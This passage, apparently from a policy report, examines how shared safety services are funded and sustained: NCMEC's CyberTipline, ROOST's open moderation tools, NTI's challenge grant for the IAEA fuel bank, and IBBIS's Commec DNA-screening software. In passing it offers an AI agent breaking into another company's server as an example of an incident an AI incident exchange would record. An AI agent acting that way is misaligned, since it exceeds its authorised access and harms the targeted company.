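A bigger budget would help NCMEC hire staff, but it would not change the court decisions that affect how it vets files. In April 2024, Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* found that NCMEC had struggled to improve its technology quickly. The researchers explained in Lawfare that NCMEC could not match the industry's pay and often lost staff to platforms' own safety teams. Court decisions had led its staff to stop vetting some files, according to The Star's *Report urges fixes to online child exploitation CyberTipline* (2024).

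NCMEC is in no immediate danger of closing. It ran a surplus every year from 2016 to 2024 and ended 2024 with net assets of $78.2m, equal to about 15 months of spending, though it may not be free to spend all of this. It also has some legal protection that the CVE programme lacks, because companies have to send their reports to its CyberTipline. Congress could not easily let NCMEC close without changing that law, but the reporting duty does not guarantee NCMEC enough money to read the reports.

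### A duty to report and a duty to look

American law requires companies to report the child sexual exploitation they know about, but using NCMEC's hash list is voluntary. By the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1m hashes with only 78 companies. More than 2,000 companies had registered to send reports, but just over 300 did so that year, and five of them sent more than 75% of all reports. Some of the companies that sent none may have had nothing to report, and others may not have looked.

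Britain's Online Safety Act goes further. Under it, Ofcom has set out measures for platforms to detect and remove known abuse images, which gives platforms a reason to want a hash list. The IWF developed Image Intercept partly to help small companies comply. The act's effect on membership is still unclear. In the year to March 2025, while Ofcom was implementing the act, the IWF gained only five members. Its income from dues rose by 9%, perhaps because of higher fees or larger members.

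A duty to look is hard to meet without software and trained reviewers. ROOST warns in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that stricter rules without better tools could leave only large, established companies able to comply. ROOST makes such tools, so it has an interest in this argument. But the small number of companies using NCMEC's list suggests that offering hashes is not enough.

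### ROOST's free tools

ROOST launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, after starting at Columbia University. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) reported more than $27m in funding for its first four years, while *Launching ROOST*, by its president, François, gave a figure of $28m. The founding partners included four technology companies (Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox), the Knight and McGovern foundations, AI Collaborative, the Project Liberty Institute and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Discord's chief legal officer chairs the board.

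In July 2025, ROOST used donors' money to acquire the technology for its first large product from Cove, a start-up that sold content moderation software. ROOST's engineers spent several months rebuilding the software so that platforms could run it themselves. They released a first version, called Coop, in February 2026 and version 1.0 in June. Coop puts suspicious content in a queue for human reviewers, matches images against hash lists and sends reports directly to the CyberTipline.

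ROOST also maintains Osprey, a program that applies a platform's rules to activity as it happens. Discord, Bluesky and Matrix use it. A third project collects AI models that platforms can use to detect harmful content.

Coop's users include the software company Notion, newsrooms and fan communities. Kyodo, a small messaging service, runs Coop for $260 a month, 60% less than the alternatives would cost. In its first two weeks with Coop, Kyodo found 19 child-safety threats that it would otherwise have missed, according to ROOST's *Coop for Kyodo* (2026). A much larger organisation, which ROOST does not name, cut its safety team's costs by about 95%. These examples come from ROOST and are probably among its best.

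Hash matching cannot find images that are not on a hash list, and offenders can now make new ones with AI. In November 2026 ROOST added a way to find unlisted images. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an image is to show abuse. Approved organisations can use it for free through Coop. OpenAI also published the classifier's weaknesses, including poorer results on images of the youngest children.

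ROOST has also begun independent research into the accuracy of detection tools. This creates a conflict of interest, because OpenAI and Google make such tools and are among ROOST's founding partners. Anyone can inspect ROOST's open-source code, which limits what a funder could hide in it, but readers of a study comparing detection tools would have to rely more on the researchers' independence.

### When the first four years end

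ROOST's launch funding averages about $6.75m a year and is meant to last until early 2029. As of December 2026, there was no public plan for replacing it. ROOST is a public charity and accepts donations, but has not announced dues or any other regular income.

Small users could not cover ROOST's costs. Kyodo saves about $390 a month, or $4,680 a year, by using Coop. To cover its costs, ROOST would need more than 1,400 platforms like Kyodo to hand over everything they save, or 75 large companies to pay $90,000 each, which is close to the top of the IWF's fee scale.

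ROOST would also find it harder to charge dues than the IWF does. Anyone can copy ROOST's software without joining, and its *Coop is now a Digital Public Good* (2026) acknowledges that some organisations use Coop without telling ROOST. ROOST cannot ask organisations it does not know about to contribute.

Let's Encrypt shows that voluntary sponsorship can work if costs stay low. Maintaining ROOST's tools may cost less than building them did, and more than 50 people have already contributed code, documentation, bug reports or reviews to Coop. ROOST could also charge companies to run the software for them, as Cove did, while keeping the code free. It would be wise for ROOST to test these options while it still has two years of funding.

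### Harms that platforms define differently

Software can hash any image, so platforms that share a hash list have to agree on which images belong on it. Criminal law settles much of this for child sexual abuse, but the decision is harder when an image falls short of the legal definition. NCMEC sometimes finds pictures of an identified victim that are suggestive but may not be illegal. It notifies the platform, which decides under its own rules whether to remove them.

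Most other harmful content has no common legal definition. Suppose a cancer support group and a children's game use the same list of images showing nudity. The support group wants to allow photographs of mastectomy scars, while the game's operator wants to block them. If the list includes these photographs, the support group has to check every match itself and loses most of the savings from sharing.

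Even a simple shared rule can fail in this way. In 1996, residents of the English town of Scunthorpe could not sign up for AOL, an internet service, because its profanity filter flagged four letters in the town's name (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026, *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*).

ROOST shares the software and lets each platform keep its own rules. In October 2026, the company Musubi added a small model called PolicyLM to ROOST's collection. PolicyLM takes a platform's policy as input and scores each piece of content against it. The support group and the game could therefore use the same model and reach different decisions about the same photograph.

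A shared model saves each platform the cost of building its own, but platforms still have to write clear rules, check the results and deal with policies that two reasonable people would read differently. ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) invited moderators to test that last problem on several models. An AI incident exchange would face a similar problem if developers disagreed about what counts as an incident, so it would do better to start with events that are easy to recognise, such as an agent breaking into another company's server.

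## The Nuclear Threat Initiative and seed money for two security bodies

ROOST's first donors paid for four years but did not settle who would pay afterwards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American charity that works against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, has helped start two shared services, and only one raised money for its upkeep in advance. The first is an international reserve of nuclear fuel, which took 13 years to open and has enough money to run until 2036. The second is an organisation that gives DNA manufacturers free software that spots dangerous orders. By 2026 the software had users on several continents, but its makers had no money for another year of work on it.

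### A $50m offer with two conditions

Most nuclear power stations run on low-enriched uranium. A country can buy this fuel abroad or enrich its own uranium, but an enrichment plant can also make material for weapons. Some countries say they need their own plant because foreign suppliers might cut them off for political reasons. A fuel reserve under international control would weaken that argument. Governments had discussed one for decades, and the founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, allowed for it, but no one had funded it.

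Sam Nunn, a former US senator who co-chaired NTI, telephoned the investor Warren Buffett in March 2005 to ask for the money, according to BuzzFeed News' *The World’s First Uranium Bank Is Getting Ready For Withdrawals*. In September 2006 Nunn offered the IAEA $50m with Buffett's backing. The IAEA announced two conditions, both with a two-year deadline:

- The IAEA had to approve the reserve.
- One or more member states had to add $100m, or low-enriched uranium of the same value.

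NTI left everything else to the IAEA and its members, including where to keep the fuel and who could buy it. Buffett called the reserve "inherently a governmental responsibility" and hoped the pledge would help governments act.

The United States allocated about $50m in December 2007. Norway then promised $5m and the United Arab Emirates $10m, bringing the total to $65m. This was still well short of the amount NTI required, and NucNet's *UAE pledges USD 10 million for international fuel bank initiative* reports that NTI moved the deadline from September 2008 to September 2009. The European Union's pledge, worth about $32m at the time, raised the total to $97m. Kuwait's $10m contribution in 2009 met NTI's financial condition, as NTI's *Warren E. Buffett* records.

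The table shows what each donor eventually paid, according to NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors* (LEU stands for low-enriched uranium).

| Donor | Pledged | Received |
|---|---|---|
| NTI | $50m | $50m |
| United States | $49.54m | $49.54m |
| European Commission | Up to €24.4m | €22.8m |
| Kuwait | $10m | $10m |
| United Arab Emirates | $10m | $10m |
| Norway | $5m | $5m |
| Kazakhstan | $400,000, plus hosting the bank | $400,000 |
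| World Nuclear Transport Institute | €10,000 | €10,000 |

NTI's challenge grant was all or nothing. With $97m from governments, the IAEA could not claim any of the $50m, so Kuwait's $10m released the full amount. This gave the last government a strong reason to pay, but it also gave earlier ones a reason to wait in case others paid instead. A deadline is supposed to discourage that. NTI weakened its deadline by extending it, but otherwise the offer would have lapsed with governments $35m short.

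### Thirteen years from pledge to fuel

The IAEA's 35-member board voted for the bank on 3 December 2010 (The Moscow Times, *UN to Start Uranium Bank*, 2010), more than a year after the extended deadline. NTI must have kept its offer open, because in *A “Breakthrough” in Global Cooperation to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* it welcomed the vote as fulfilling the conditions.

Most of the delay came later.

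| Date | Step | Time since the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Governments' pledges pass $100m | Under three years |
| December 2010 | The IAEA's board approves the bank | 4 years 3 months |
| July 2011 | Kazakhstan offers to host it | 4 years 10 months |
| August 2015 | Kazakhstan and the IAEA sign an agreement | 8 years 11 months |
| August 2017 | The storage building opens | 10 years 11 months |
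| November 2018 | The IAEA signs contracts to buy fuel | 12 years 2 months |
| October 2019 | The first fuel arrives and the bank starts operating | 13 years 1 month |

Kazakhstan's offer took four years to become a signed agreement. Exchange Monitor reported then that the fuel bank would open in two years. The building at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant was ready on time but stood empty for another two years. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA buys LEU for fuel bank*, the fuel contracts were the IAEA's largest purchase since its foundation in 1957.

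Russia set up a similar reserve much faster. The IAEA's board approved it in November 2009, and by December 2010 it held 120 tonnes of fuel, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Russia's state nuclear company, Rosatom, ran that reserve, whereas the IAEA had to find a host country for its own bank and buy the fuel on the market. No single supplier country owns the IAEA's bank, which matters to a buyer worried that politics could disrupt its supply.

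The French company Orano delivered the first fuel, and Kazakhstan's Kazatomprom delivered the rest soon afterwards. Together the two shipments could fill the core of one large reactor, according to NucNet. A country can buy from the bank only as a last resort and at the market price, and the IAEA uses the proceeds to refill the stock.

The donors' $150m paid for the building and the fuel, and IAEA's *Fully stocked and operational* estimates that it will also cover running costs until 2036. The bank takes nothing from the agency's regular budget. It is much harder to tell whether the bank has stopped any country from enriching uranium, because a reassured country may never need to buy from it, and a country that wants weapons would not be satisfied with reactor fuel.

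### How seed money affects other donors

In *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002), the economists John List and David Lucking-Reiley tested whether people give more when a campaign already has some of the money it needs. They randomly split 3,000 Florida households into six groups of 500 and wrote to them on behalf of a university research centre, asking each group to help buy one $3,000 computer.

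Each letter said that the centre already had 10%, 33% or 67% of the price. Two groups got each percentage, and the letters to one of them added that the centre would return all gifts if it missed its target.

| Share already funded | Still needed for two computers | Given by 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5,400 | About $580 |
| 33% | $4,000 | About $1,670 |
| 67% | $2,000 | About $3,260 |

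Gifts rose almost sixfold between the lowest share and the highest. More households gave, and the average gift was larger. Promising a refund raised gifts by about 20%.

A large first gift may reassure people that somebody has checked the project, and may also make them feel that their own gift will help finish it. The experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, because a computer that is two-thirds funded also needs less money.

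NTI's $50m was a third of the fuel bank's total, the same share as in the experiment's middle groups. But the households heard about money the centre already had, while the IAEA would receive NTI's money only if governments also contributed. The experiment is therefore better evidence for announcing an unconditional first gift than for setting a condition.

It is also weak evidence of how governments behave. List and Lucking-Reiley could average over thousands of households that decided separately and gave small sums. The fuel bank had five main government donors, counting the EU as one, and the United States supplied almost half of what NTI had asked for. Governments can negotiate with one another, need approval for their budgets and have diplomatic reasons to give. The United States might have paid without NTI's offer. But the first government money arrived within 15 months of the offer,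 after decades of talk, so NTI probably at least brought the decision forward.

### A seed grant for DNA screening

NTI's second project concerns companies that make DNA to order. Most customers are ordinary researchers, but someone could order parts of a dangerous virus. To guard against this, a company can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is.

NTI developed the plan for an independent body to promote such safeguards and took it to Founders Pledge, a charity through which entrepreneurs give. In 2023 Founders Pledge provided $3m to launch the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), now a Swiss foundation. In *International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science*, Founders Pledge recommended general support for IBBIS's first three years.

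IBBIS used part of its founding grant to develop Commec, a free program that NTI had started. Commec checks DNA orders against sequences that governments regulate. A version released in July 2026 ran 100 times faster and needed a much smaller download, so companies could use it on cheaper computers. Its users include Dynegene, a large Chinese DNA manufacturer, and companies in the United States and Europe.

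IBBIS's *Scaling adoption of synthesis screening outside the US and EU* reports percentages which imply that the number of organisations considering, testing or using Commec rose from 28 to 34 in one quarter of 2026, and from three to six in China. Adoption takes a median of seven months from first contact, and all the organisations that IBBIS highlighted as successes that quarter had met its staff in person. IBBIS therefore needs money for travel and support, even though it gives the software away.

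By autumn 2026 the founding grant no longer covered this work. IBBIS's *Continued development of Commec* warned that the program would go into maintenance mode in November unless donors gave more money. IBBIS asked for at least $206,000, which would pay for one full-time developer, computing and some overheads. It wanted $343,500 to complete its plans for 2027, or $420,500 to complete them faster. The appeal had received no bids on Manifund, though IBBIS had also submitted it to Lightcone Commons.

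Donors were funding other parts of IBBIS's work. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder and IBBIS's main source of new money over the previous year, supported its work on standards and policy. Grantmaking.ai paid for six months of work by a specialist who persuades companies to use Commec. IBBIS could therefore recruit new users for Commec, but it might have to stop developing the program.

In November Sentinel Bio also hired Tessa Alexanian, who had led Commec since 2024, to run its DNA security programme. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) describes the hire as a way to speed up work across the whole field. That may be right, and IBBIS had a successor ready. But fewer than 50 people work full time on DNA synthesis security, so a funder that hires from this group can easily weaken an organisation it supports.

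### SecureDNA as the alternative

SecureDNA is the only other free screening tool still in active development. Its differences from Commec affect what each tool costs to maintain.

| | Commec | SecureDNA |
|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | On the company's own computers | As an online service that receives encrypted sequences |
| Who can see the list of dangerous sequences | Anyone | Only the people who run the service |
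| Shortest sequence it checks | 50 bases | 30 bases |
| Who installs updates | Each company | The service |

Commec's users supply their own computing, so each extra user costs IBBIS little beyond support. But IBBIS cannot make users install updates, and it avoids listing less obvious threats because anyone can read Commec's data. SecureDNA can keep its list secret and update it for everyone at once, but its servers have to be kept running.

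If IBBIS stopped work, another group could take over Commec's code. Many companies could also switch to SecureDNA, but Commec is the only free tool that works entirely offline. For that reason, three manufacturers of benchtop machines, which print DNA in a customer's laboratory, have shown interest in Commec.

### Why careful companies ask for a law

Free software removes only part of the cost of screening. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) cites a study in which checking one customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210, so on a new customer's first $70 order, the human check would cost about a fifth of the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2%.

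A DNA manufacturer that skips screening can keep the money it saves or charge less. Its customers get the same DNA, and most of the benefit of screening goes to people who will never buy any. Manufacturers also have little to fear from lawsuits, since investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker. *Next steps for access to safe, secure DNA synthesis*, by staff at the manufacturer Twist Bioscience, describes a further problem: as DNA gets cheaper, screening makes up a larger part of the price.

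Many large manufacturers have screened voluntarily for more than a decade, but too few others have joined them. IFP sets the target at 80% of providers, because someone with bad intentions can otherwise find a company that doesn't screen. In its model, going from 10% to 20% brings almost no benefit, while protection improves quickly above 50% to 60%. Roughly 200 companies make gene-length DNA, so the target is about 160. Even if all 34 organisations in contact with IBBIS were such companies and adopted Commec, they would make up only about a fifth of that target.

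Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds that the industry supports legal requirements for screening. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to support them, since a law would impose the same cost on their rivals.

The United States has introduced a partial screening requirement. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must check customers and screen every order of 50 or more bases with a tool that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

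The U.S. DNA screening policy does not cover privately funded buyers, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out. A supplier that sells only to them can still avoid the cost of screening. NIST's work also depends on available funding, and a later administration could change the policy. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole market.

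A wider law would create more demand for screening tools, but it would not guarantee money for Commec. Companies could buy a commercial product or use Commec for free. Commec might also eventually fail NIST's tests if IBBIS stopped updating it.

### What a challenge grant needs

A challenge grant needs a host that other donors will trust with their money. NTI chose the IAEA, to which the governments already belonged and whose board gave them a place to settle the rules. The UK's AI Security Institute offered similar reassurance to the governments and companies behind the Alignment Project. IBBIS, as a young nonprofit, still had to earn that trust, so an ordinary seed grant was a better start for it.

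The condition also has to suit what the money will buy. NTI's demand for the full $100m made sense because the IAEA wanted enough fuel for one reactor core, and half a core would have been much less useful. If NTI had instead added 50 cents to each government dollar, it would have owed $48.5m when pledges reached $97m, and Kuwait's contribution would have mattered less.

Standards for DNA screening can be developed in smaller steps. IBBIS hosts the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, whose members have classified more than 1.1m sequences by risk. In July 2025 Sentinel Bio offered to match industry contributions to the consortium, up to $175,000, and IBBIS has claimed more than 80% of that. Each contribution brings in matching money immediately, without IBBIS having to reach a fundraising target first.

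Matching funds have not made the consortium financially secure. IBBIS's *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)* reports that the consortium receives more than $100,000 a year in membership fees and has enough money to last until the end of 2026. The consortium's full budget for 2027 is $539,800. Fees of $100,000 would cover about 19% of that, or 62% of the minimum budget of $162,500.

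NTI could wait 13 years because uranium enrichment was already a familiar technology and the fuel would remain usable. Work on a screening tool cannot be delayed that long. Monrad and colleagues had to change their strategy because of technical advances in the previous six months, including AI that could help people evade screening. In a field that changes this quickly, a donor could pay for the first team immediately and attach conditions only to later money, as Coefficient Giving did with Resolution.

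The two projects differ most in upkeep. Running Commec for twenty years at $343,500 a year would cost about $6.9m before inflation, less than a twentieth of what donors gave the fuel bank. A donor could pay this in advance, but keeping the software up to date as the threat changes may require more staff than today's budget allows. Company dues, which work well for the Internet Watch Foundation, could also cover the cost. If 160 DNA manufacturers split Commec's yearly budget equally, each would pay about $2,150. They would be more likely to agree if every rival had to screen too, though some could still benefit without paying.
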